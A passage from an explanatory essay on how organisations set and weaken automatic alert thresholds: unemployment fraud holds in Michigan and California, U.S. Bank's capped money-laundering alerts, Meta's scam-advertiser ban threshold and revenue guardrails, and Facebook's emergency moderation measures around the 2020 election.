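Suppose each fraudulent claim cost $19,000, roughly the largest first payment. If 7% of claims were fraudulent, releasing them all would be better than holding them if the delay did more than about $1,430 of harm to a genuine claimant. At an 8% fraud rate, the threshold would be about $1,650. Genuine claimants would eventually get their benefits, so the harm comes from problems the delay causes, such as debt or eviction. Until late July, someone on the maximum benefit went without $962 a week. If staff had worked through the backlog at an even pace,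 the average wait would have been about six months, and it's hard to believe a wait that long would do less than $1,650 of harm.

The decision was therefore defensible if the estimated fraud rates were accurate and the only alternative was a very long wait. The second condition is doubtful because claimants had been able to upload identity documents since early June, which gave the agency a quicker way to sort them. The agency was already clearing some cases this way, but it had also found reason to worry that its checks were too easy to pass.

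Deloitte noted that the mass clearances in April and June led the agency to pay claims that later proved fraudulent. This is weak evidence that the June clearance was a mistake, because about 1 in 13 of the released claims was expected to be fraudulent. Showing a mistake would require the actual fraud rate among those claims. The June decision began with an estimate of what the trigger was catching, but Deloitte reports no such estimate for the April changes.

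### California removes its stop-payment alerts

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. Normally, if a claimant's identity was in doubt, EDD's system put a stop-payment alert on the claim until staff had confirmed it. From April to August, EDD removed these alerts from many claims to speed up payment. Its leaders believed that other safeguards would still block the payments, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021).

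They were partly right, because the other safeguards usually blocked future payments but let through payments for past weeks. One person filed a claim on 3 August and said they had lost work on 2 February. EDD's system stopped the claim the same day, but EDD then waived the alert and paid almost $22,000 for the previous 26 weeks. EDD never managed to confirm the claimant's identity.

EDD paid over $1 billion in this way on almost 77,000 claims whose claimants it could not verify. It paid $490 million on another 93,000 claims whose claimants it later confirmed were genuine. So about 55% of the roughly 170,000 claims that EDD paid after lifting an alert belonged to the right person. If all the others were fraudulent, the alerts' precision was 45%, which is high for a fraud trigger.

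The true figure is probably lower, because some genuine claimants never reply to a request for documents and so remain unverified. In a later round of checks, around the end of 2020, EDD told 1.1 million people to verify their identities. By mid-February about 409,000 had done so, but 454,000 had never opened the email, and EDD classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Fraudsters may also ignore such emails, so these numbers don't show how many of the 77,000 were genuine.

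The alerts could still have been worth keeping at a much lower precision. The unverified claims received about $13,000 each on average, compared with about $5,300 for the verified ones. Treating $13,000 as the cost of a miss gives these break-even points:

| Share of the 77,000 claims that were fraudulent | Precision of the alerts | Holding was cheaper if a delay cost a genuine claimant less than |
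|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | $10,800 |
| Half | 23% | $3,800 |
| One in ten | 4.5% | $620 |

If at least half of the flagged claims were fraudulent, a delay of a few weeks would probably have been worth it. If only a tenth were, EDD may have been right to lift the alerts, although for the wrong reason.

EDD couldn't have made this calculation because it had never measured how well its fraud tools worked. State law required its director to review them periodically, but the auditor found no sign of a review since 2015. EDD also hadn't totaled its payments to suspicious claims until the auditor asked it to. This fits the prediction that people who weaken a trigger have rarely measured what it was catching.

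EDD tightened its controls just as bluntly. In September 2020 it told Bank of America, which issued the debit cards that carried the benefits, to freeze 344,000 accounts. Genuine claimants couldn't pay for rent or food. After a public outcry, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all the accounts, again without analysis. The bank refused, citing its own legal duty to prevent fraud.

EDD had no rule for when to lift a freeze. The bank would not release a claimant's money until EDD had verified that person, but EDD had no central record of which accounts were frozen. An outside consultant judged 72,000 of the accounts to be at low risk of fraud. By 10 December EDD had verified about 7,500 claimants. Elaine Howle, the state auditor at the time, later told CalMatters (2023) that the department's behaviour was "almost like a pendulum".

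EDD went further on New Year's Eve, when it suspended 1.4 million accounts and asked their holders to prove their identities. Many went at least a month without payment, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that EDD should have taken a more rational approach than suspending accounts en masse without warning, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*.

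### The losses and the agencies' defence

Both states' estimates of their losses grew. In mid-2020 Michigan expected to lose "hundreds of millions" of dollars to impostors. By December 2021 Deloitte put the figure at $2.7 to $2.8 billion, plus $5.6 to $5.7 billion paid to real people who had probably misrepresented their eligibility. A state audit reported by Bridge Michigan put the total at $10.2 billion, but that included payments to everyone who was ineligible or potentially ineligible, even people who had not tried to deceive anyone. California's estimate rose from $10.4 billion to at least $20 billion, more than 11% of the benefits it had paid since the pandemic began, according to KTVU's *California's unemployment fraud reaches at least $20 billion*.

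The weakened triggers can't explain all of this. California's missing alerts accounted for about $1 billion of the first $10.4 billion. EDD also lost money by acting slowly on suspicious addresses and by failing to check claims against prison records, a failure that cost an estimated $810 million.

Both agencies blamed the federal programme for much of the rest, with some justification. In *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities 2021* (2021), California's Employment Development Department identified fraud in 24.4% of the money paid under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, but in only 0.74% of regular unemployment benefits. Because the fraud rate was 33 times as high in the federal programme, a far larger share of the claims flagged by an equally accurate identity check would have been fraudulent. Both states could have relaxed checks on regular claims while keeping them for the new federal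 programme, where employers could not vouch for the claimant.

The federal money may also have made the losses easier to bear. Michigan's department pointed out that many of the losses involved federal funds and did not affect the state's unemployment trust fund. But no document shows that officials weakened the checks for this reason.

Michigan's agency argued that politicians and advocates had demanded fast payment, that federal rules kept changing and that its computer system was too old to handle the work. The state also said that over 99% of eligible claimants had received benefits and that the agency had prevented nearly $43.7 billion in fraud. The department accepted Deloitte's conclusion that the changes had increased the agency's exposure to fraud. The agency acknowledged in 2023 that it had made mistakes.

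In its reply to the audit, the California Employment Development Department (EDD, 2021) admitted that it had "undeniably struggled" to pay people on time while preventing fraud. It stressed that it had stopped 1.6 million suspicious claims before paying them, and that the federal government had given states too little help against organised crime. The auditor answered that federal officials had warned states about fraud as early as April and May 2020. She estimated that EDD had blocked about $12.8 billion, not much more than the $10.4 billion it had let through.

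Both states later tried to make their triggers harder to remove in a hurry. California's auditor told EDD to work out before the next recession which checks it could relax and what the consequences would be, and EDD agreed. In December 2021 Michigan's governor barred the agency from suspending Fraud Manager or similar software for any reason without approval from the head of the department above it. This made someone outside the office that has to clear the backlog clearly responsible for the decision, but the department head answers to the same governor and would face the same complaints about late payments.

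Michigan replaced its old computer system on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that state officials said the new one would automate routine tasks so that staff could spend more time on complicated claims. The new system has not yet had to handle a surge like that of 2020.

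## U.S. Bank caps its money-laundering alerts to fit its staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited its money-laundering alerts for about ten years. It was not responding to an emergency, as Michigan and California were when they removed their fraud holds over a few weeks. The bank's own staff had tested what the bank was missing because of these limits and told their superiors.

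### From payment to report

US law requires banks to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that it involves criminal money or has no lawful purpose. These suspicious activity reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and help the police investigate money laundering and other crimes. A large bank handles too many payments for its staff to check them all, so software picks out the ones to examine.

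From 2004 U.S. Bank used SearchSpace, a commercial program that was rule-based software, not a modern AI model. It raised alerts in two ways, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in a *Statement of Facts* that the bank's parent company accepted as accurate. A tool called the Security Blanket scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. Separate rules, which the bank called queries, searched for suspicious patterns, such as a run of large cash withdrawals.

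An investigator then looked through the account, asked the branch about anything odd, and either closed the alert or filed a report. The alert didn't stop the payment, so a false alarm took some of an investigator's time but, unlike a frozen benefit claim, usually didn't harm the customer.

### A fixed number of alerts

On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. In internal memos, it usually justified the cuts by saying that the queries were more likely to find suspicious activity, so investigators should concentrate on them. But the bank had only 22 queries, and it also capped the six that produced the most alerts.

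A cap on alerts raises the threshold whenever transaction volume grows. Suppose the bank investigates the 500 highest scores each month, and that in every million transactions, 500 score above 80, 250 above 90 and 125 above 95. The threshold is then 80 at one million transactions a month, 90 at two million and 95 at four million.

| Transactions a month | Number scoring above 80 | Threshold that yields 500 alerts | Scoring above 80 but not investigated |
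|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 million | 1,000 | 90 | 500 |
| 4 million | 2,000 | 95 | 1,500 |

The threshold also rises, without anyone deciding to raise it, if customers start laundering more money. More transactions then look suspicious, but the cap still allows only 500 alerts, so a transaction has to look more suspicious to trigger one. Managers who watch the monthly total will see no change.

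The bank also stopped its queries from raising an alert on any account that had set one off in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A 2013 review of just three queries found that this rule had blocked about 6,888 "productive" alerts, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In June 2013, wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, set off alerts. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

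For much of this period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. Fixed caps allowed it to avoid hiring more.

### Testing just below the threshold

From 2007 the bank had a cheap way to find out what its caps excluded, called below-threshold testing.

1. Each month, staff took a small sample of cases that had narrowly missed the limit for an alert.
2. Investigators examined these cases as if they had set off an alert.
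3. Staff counted how many led to a suspicious activity report.
4. If the share was high, the limit was too strict. The bank could then lower it and test again just below the new limit, until the extra alerts were no longer worth the work.

The bank made little progress on the last step. By October 2009 staff had tested 47 cases that year and filed reports on 17, or 36%, although the figure in the memo describing the result is 26%. According to FinCEN, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a report over the past year. The rate for individual queries ranged from 30% to 80%.

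At 50%, one investigation would have found something to report for every one that was wasted. By the rule in the first section, ignoring these alerts made sense only if missing a reportable case did no more harm than wasting an investigator's time. The staff who set the limits wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts.

In April 2012 the bank ended the tests and kept the caps. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers found by testing would eventually cross the limit anyway. The employee who came up with this reason admitted to a colleague that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. The U.S. Attorney's Office concluded that the bank stopped testing mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank didn't have the staff to deal with.

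U.S. Bank kept the caps even though its compliance managers had a good estimate of what they were missing. This is evidence against the idea that organisations weaken triggers because they can't see what the triggers prevent. The bank paid for investigators, while the harm from unreported crime fell mostly on other people.

### Warnings and concealment

Staff noted as early as 2005 that the alert limits increasingly depended on staffing, and called this a risk. In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that his team was "stretched dangerously thin". He expected suspicious activity reports to be 47% higher than in 2007 and police inquiries to be 123% higher, with only 15.6% more staff. He asked for a meeting and got no answer, so he wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

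The staff shortage also blocked new alerts. In July 2010 employees proposed reviewing the accounts of customers named in legal demands, including grand jury subpoenas, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that the reviews weren't practical until he had the staff.

An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, repeatedly warned against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. Documents the OCC received in 2008 and 2010 included monthly alert targets and test results, but bank officials didn't disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The OCC also recommended an independent check of SearchSpace, but the employee who ran the software wrote the review and had a colleague sign it.

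In 2012 the bank hired a new chief compliance officer and a new anti-money-laundering officer. Their predecessors discouraged them from removing the caps, saying the OCC already knew. The new anti-money-laundering officer still ordered an end to the Security Blanket's quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, the same number as before.

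Later that year the new officers described the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive. The former chief compliance officer, who had been promoted but still oversaw the programme, removed those passages, so the chief executive may have known much less than the compliance managers.

The concealment began to fail in early 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence of the caps. That June, the bank's new chief risk officer brought in outside lawyers to investigate, and the bank lifted its caps on queries the same year.

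### What the bank missed and what it paid

Under a 2015 agreement with the OCC, the bank reviewed old transactions. The reviews produced 24,179 new alerts and led to 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports, covering over $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. Most of the others concerned high-risk customers or money transfers by people without accounts, which the software had never monitored. Each review covered only about six months, so the bank probably missed far more over the whole period.

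Even an alert that reached an investigator could be closed without being resolved. In April 2011 SearchSpace flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a major customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business. An analyst asked the branch for an explanation, but a branch employee hesitated to contact the customer for fear of losing a valuable relationship. As the deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without an answer. Tucker was convicted of racketeering, fraud and money laundering in 2017.

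In February 2018 the bank and its parent agreed to pay $613 million. The parent forfeited $453 million and the OCC received $75 million, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). FinCEN received $70 million and the Federal Reserve received $15 million (Federal Reserve, 2018). Prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years on condition that the bank continued its reforms. By then the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

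If the caps let the bank avoid employing about 200 more investigators for five years, at $100,000 each a year, they would have saved it $100 million. Even with a $613 million penalty, the bank could have expected to save money overall if its chance of getting caught was less than about 1 in 6. The penalty also covered the bank's failure to report Tucker, so the deterrent against capping alerts alone was weaker.

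Fines on a bank also fall on its shareholders, who didn't set the caps, but in March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate, and that he hadn't done enough about the caps or the staffing. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*, FinCEN had never before penalised a bank compliance officer for failing to prevent such violations.

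ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported that some people thought the fine might be illegal, because only the anti-money-laundering officer and the board are formally accountable for the programme. If they are right, an executive could deny a trigger the staff it needs without being personally liable for the result.

### Similar failures at other banks

U.S. Bank had a public warning two years before it ended its tests. In March 2010, FinCEN fined Wachovia, another large American bank, $110 million (*Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank*, 2010). Wachovia handled over six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks but repeatedly adjusted its software to keep alerts on those banks at about 300 a month. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) found that the limit depended only on how many staff were available. After Wachovia removed its caps,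 the number of wire alerts began to fluctuate and sometimes exceeded 500.

TD Bank saved money by excluding most cheque activity and all domestic automated transfers from its software's checks. As a result, it monitored only about 8% of its transaction volume, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. About $18.3 trillion went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had also insisted that budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget, should not grow from year to year. TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion, the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.

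The closest parallel to U.S. Bank is Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America. Its software scored groups of suspicious events, and staff investigated only those scoring 20 or more. Internal analyses showed that many groups below 20 would probably have led to reports, but Merrill kept the threshold for years, according to FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch's $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams*. Merrill lowered the threshold in December 2023, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $7.5 million in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*.

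Bank of America had a similar problem. The OCC (2024) found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should lead to an investigation, and found that the bank had too few resources to investigate. In October 2026 the bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the law, and the government announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion. The bank had failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026).

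### Are the extra alerts worth the cost?

Banks argue that lower thresholds mostly create useless work. U.S. Bank's look-back partly supports this, since it produced one report for about every 11 new alerts. Earlier tests had found a far higher rate of suspicious cases, but they sampled only just below the limit, where suspicious activity is most likely. A report doesn't prove a crime, and FinCEN didn't say how many of the late reports led to prosecutions.

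The look-back still suggests that many of the extra alerts were worth investigating. If each investigation had cost $500, each report would have cost about $5,700, and the average report covered $339,000 of transactions. The investigations would have been a waste only if the harm from missing a report were less than 2% of that sum.

US regulators have moved some way towards the banks' view. In April 2026 FinCEN and other agencies proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was keeping criminals out and "not burying America's banks in more red tape", as DLA Piper (2026) reported. Under the proposal, a programme can count as effective without catching every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The proposal would also direct more resources towards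 higher-risk customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July. Under these proposals, a bank could more easily defend raising a threshold if its tests had found little suspicious activity just above it. U.S. Bank's tests had instead suggested that its thresholds were too high.

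A bank with a properly established anti-money-laundering programme would face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. Years of capping alerts from a bank's main queries would probably still count as such a failure, but a single badly set threshold might not. Regulators would have to rely more on banks to keep testing their own thresholds and act on the results.

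## Meta's 95 percent threshold for banning suspected scam advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gets almost all of its revenue from advertising, and some of its advertisers are scammers. Its software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Likely scammers who score lower can keep advertising at a higher price. Meta limited how much revenue enforcement could cost, whereas U.S. Bank had limited its alerts to suit the size of its staff.

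Most of what outsiders know about the threshold comes from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in late 2025, in articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view" of how the company deals with fraud.

### How penalty bids work

A business must win an automated auction to place an ad on Facebook or Instagram. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that the business is a fraud. Since 2024, Meta has made likely scammers who fall below the ban threshold pay more to win, a policy it calls "penalty bids."

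Suppose showing an ad to 1,000 people normally costs $10. One scammer expects to take $12 from those people, and another expects to take $50. If the penalty doubles the price to $20, the first scammer drops out. The second still makes $30, and Meta earns twice as much from the ad. A higher price therefore drives out the least profitable scams first and leaves the ones that take the most from the people who see them.

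Stone said penalty bids were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in tests over the following months, scam reports fell and total ad revenue dropped slightly. If so, penalty bids helped somewhat against scams, and the higher prices recovered only part of the revenue Meta lost.

### What a 95% threshold says about costs

If a ban were Meta's only option, a 95% threshold would amount to counting a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer active, by the cost rule in the first section, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. Meta would ban none of ten advertisers who each had a 90% chance of being fraudsters, leaving about nine scammers active to spare about one honest business.

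Penalty bids change this reading, because Meta is now choosing between a ban and a higher price. Suppose the penalty prevents half of the harm that a scammer does, and costs an honest business a tenth as much as a ban would. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, F the cost of a wrongful ban and M the cost of leaving a scammer active without a penalty. Then

```
expected cost of a ban     = (1 − p) × F
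expected cost of a penalty = (1 − p) × 0.1 × F + p × 0.5 × M
```

At a probability of 95%, the two are equal if F is about 10.6 times M. Other assumptions give other ratios.

| Share of a scammer's harm that the penalty prevents | Cost of the penalty to an honest business, as a share of the cost of a ban | Ratio of F to M implied by a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19 |
| 50% | 10% | 10.6 |
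| 80% | 10% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 34 |

The threshold ranges from fairly easy to very hard to defend, depending on how much of the harm the penalty stops. Stone didn't say how far scam reports had fallen in the tests, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

A small shop that finds its customers through Instagram may lose most of its sales overnight if it is wrongly banned. But a scammer who spends $1,000 on ads has to take more than $1,000 from victims to make a profit, so a wrongful ban would have to cost an honest business more than $10,000 to be ten times as bad as missing that scammer. A permanent ban could plausibly cost that much, but a suspension that the business could end in two days by proving its identity is much less likely to. A better reset rule would therefore justify a lower threshold.

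A company can also impose a penalty when the evidence supports a suspension. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company but gave no date. When Reuters visited the address listed for the company's headquarters, it found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing. Meta might have discovered this through an identity check, but it learned nothing new about the company by charging it more.

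### The revenue limit, the strikes and the expected fines

In February 2025 Meta's managers told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take actions that could cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and explained that the limit covered both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake.

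The cost rule assigns no cost to a correct ban, but Meta counted correct bans as losses, so the team would have used up its allowance faster by catching more scammers.

It is harder to say how tight the limit was, because when Meta removes an ad, another bidder takes the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. The $135 million limit was only about 4% of the $3.5 billion that staff estimated Meta earned every six months from scam ads with a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. But if the replacements paid 90% as much, the team could have removed $1.35 billion worth of scam ads before reaching the limit.

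Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and could have done that within the limit only if other ads replaced nearly all the lost revenue. Still, the manager's message suggests that the people doing the work were expected to stay within the limit.

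In 2024 Meta also blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some big spenders, known as High Value Accounts, could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

If each flag were wrong half the time and the errors were independent, the chance that all eight were wrong would be 1 in 256. Real errors are not independent, because software that misreads one ad will probably misread similar ones. Large advertisers could reasonably be allowed more strikes, because a company that runs a million honest ads would collect 1,000 false flags if the software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000. But that is a reason to judge advertisers by the share of their ads that break the rules, not to give scammers extra chances for spending heavily.

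Fines gave Meta little reason to be stricter. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads but earned about $7 billion a year from the ads it considered most clearly fraudulent. In November 2024 staff wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". They also wrote that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

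Taiwan made the fines much larger. In 2024 its regulators ordered big platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, and told Meta it would owe $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan reported far larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but it had also introduced its own software to scan ads and a website for reporting fraud.

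The rule also moved some of the harm to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere, so Meta recovered much of the revenue. Staff recognised that only worldwide verification would prevent this, and estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue. Policy staff planned to announce it in 2025, but Meta's leaders changed their minds.

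### The team that halved banned ads from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies bought $18.4 billion of ads from Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and it set up a team to deal with them. During the second half of 2024 the team cut the share to 9%.

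Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause. Staff attributed this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Reuters couldn't find out what he had said or what the pivot involved. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese ad agencies. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reported that Meta reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies, which brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke the rules. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen from 9% back to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China, an increase that would be worth about $1.3 billion a year at 2024 sales levels.

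Meta disputes this interpretation. Stone said the company had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024, after seeing how many of their ads broke the rules.

Meta believed that about a quarter of all the scam and banned-product ads on its platforms came from China, and the team had just shown that it could halve them. Moving staff from China to a global effort could still have been the right decision if they prevented more harm that way. In February 2025 managers stopped trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone attributed this choice to a focus on the most dangerous scams worldwide.

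Like U.S. Bank, Meta had measured what its enforcement was achieving before it cut back, so it can't have done so because it was unaware of the benefits, and most of the harm fell on people outside the company.

Meta also waited for a person to review flagged ads bought through its main Chinese partner agencies before taking them down. That review could take days or never happen. Meta's software often removed flagged ads from most other advertisers at once. Meta called the agencies' exemption "mistake prevention", and some agencies advertised it to clients as protection against suspension.

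In May 2025 staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and found that over 75% of the spending came from protected accounts. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners who controlled them. A colleague replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month. Stone said that these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

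Rob Leathern, a former Facebook executive, suggested to Lazarus that Meta use a simpler trigger, measuring how often each agency's ads break the rules and dropping the agencies that stay above a set level. Meta could judge an agency with far more confidence than a new advertiser because an agency places so many ads. Meta chose to pay agencies a lower commission if they brought in too many bad ads, again using a financial penalty instead of a cutoff.

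### Has scam advertising fallen?

Stone called the estimate that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive", because it included many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. A Meta representative later said that "real scams" might have made up 3 to 4% of revenue that year, according to The Media Leader. That is $5 billion to $7 billion, close to the internal estimate for the most clearly fraudulent ads.

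Meta also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is the better evidence of progress, since a platform can remove more scams because it receives more of them. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* pointed out that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but comparing the two companies' removal counts has the same weakness.

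But reports can also fall because people stop bothering to make them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages. Regularly checking a random sample of ads and publishing the share that turned out to be fraudulent would answer the question better than either number.

### Lawsuits, verification and the European Commission

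In March, Meta (2026) said it would expand identity checks so that verified advertisers brought in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. This looks like the tightening that was predicted in the first section to follow once a harm became public. But the share had already risen from 55% in 2024, so publicity can't explain the whole increase. Meta expects the unverified 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

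Several governments have sued Meta. The US Virgin Islands did so in December 2025 and, according to VI Consortium (2026), wants Meta to give up its profits from scam ads. In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California accused Meta of using the revenue guardrails to block enforcement that cost too much (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), an announcement from a law firm working for the county, adds the allegation that Meta profits from deception through penalty bids. The county relies heavily on the documents Reuters described, and no court has ruled on these claims.

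Private plaintiffs have had mixed results. Meta's main defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Early in 2026 a federal judge let a suit by investors who said they had lost over $300 million go ahead, because Meta's own tools might have helped to create the scam ads, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. A judge later dismissed what appears to be the same case, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims, Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reported. Another federal judge dismissed a suit over fake property ads in June, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

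In September Meta asked an appeals court to end a suit by users who had lost money to fake ads. It argued that its terms of service don't commit it to the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)).

Europe poses the largest threat to Meta's calculation about fines. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the EU. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, through measures such as advertiser verification, and to make it easier for users to report large numbers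 of suspected scams.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 figures. That is twelve times what Meta had expected to pay, and more than it earned in a year from its most clearly fraudulent ads.

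## Emergency limits and automatic removals on Facebook and YouTube

Facebook and YouTube also use automatic triggers that can remove or hide an ordinary user's post or video, or close its comments. In 2020 both companies tightened these triggers during an emergency and relaxed them afterwards. In 2025 Meta made a lasting decision to remove less, and it has since published figures on its mistakes and on the harmful content that remains.

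### Facebook's temporary measures around the 2020 election

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook drew up a list of temporary restrictions that its staff called "break the glass" measures. Several were automatic. Software removed posts at a lower confidence level than usual, before any employee reviewed them, and limited the spread of live videos that seemed to be about the election, according to the company's own account, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). Another measure froze comments in groups with a record of hate speech, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Facebook also slowed the growth of political groups and made posts that seemed likely to incite violence less visible, according to Michigan Public (2021).

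Treating such measures as temporary makes sense because the same score is stronger evidence of harm during unrest than in a calm week. Suppose that normally 10 of every 100 posts with a certain score incite violence. If incitement becomes seven times as common and the number of similar-looking harmless posts stays the same, 70 inciting posts and 90 harmless ones will have that score, and the probability that such a post is harmful will rise from 10% to 44%. Missing an inciting post may also do more damage when a crowd is already gathering. By the cost rule in the first section, both changes justify removing posts at a lower score, and both disappear when calm returns.

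Facebook's reset rule depended on signals such as the number of user-reported posts. Rosen wrote that the company gradually turned off some measures once those signals fell to their earlier levels, and left many others on until the inauguration. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) dates the rollback to between late November and mid-December.

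On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. Users reported posts for inciting violence at about seven times the hourly rate of the week before, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. That afternoon Facebook said it would automatically disable comments on posts in groups where hate speech or incitement became frequent. *Our Response to the Violence in Washington* (Rosen and Bickert, 2021) listed this among several "additional" measures, but internal documents show that Facebook had frozen comments on some group posts in 2020 and then stopped. The company also required more group administrators to approve posts before they appeared, and used AI to demote posts that probably broke its rules. At least one measure, a ban on recommending civic groups to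 users, had stayed on since before the election.

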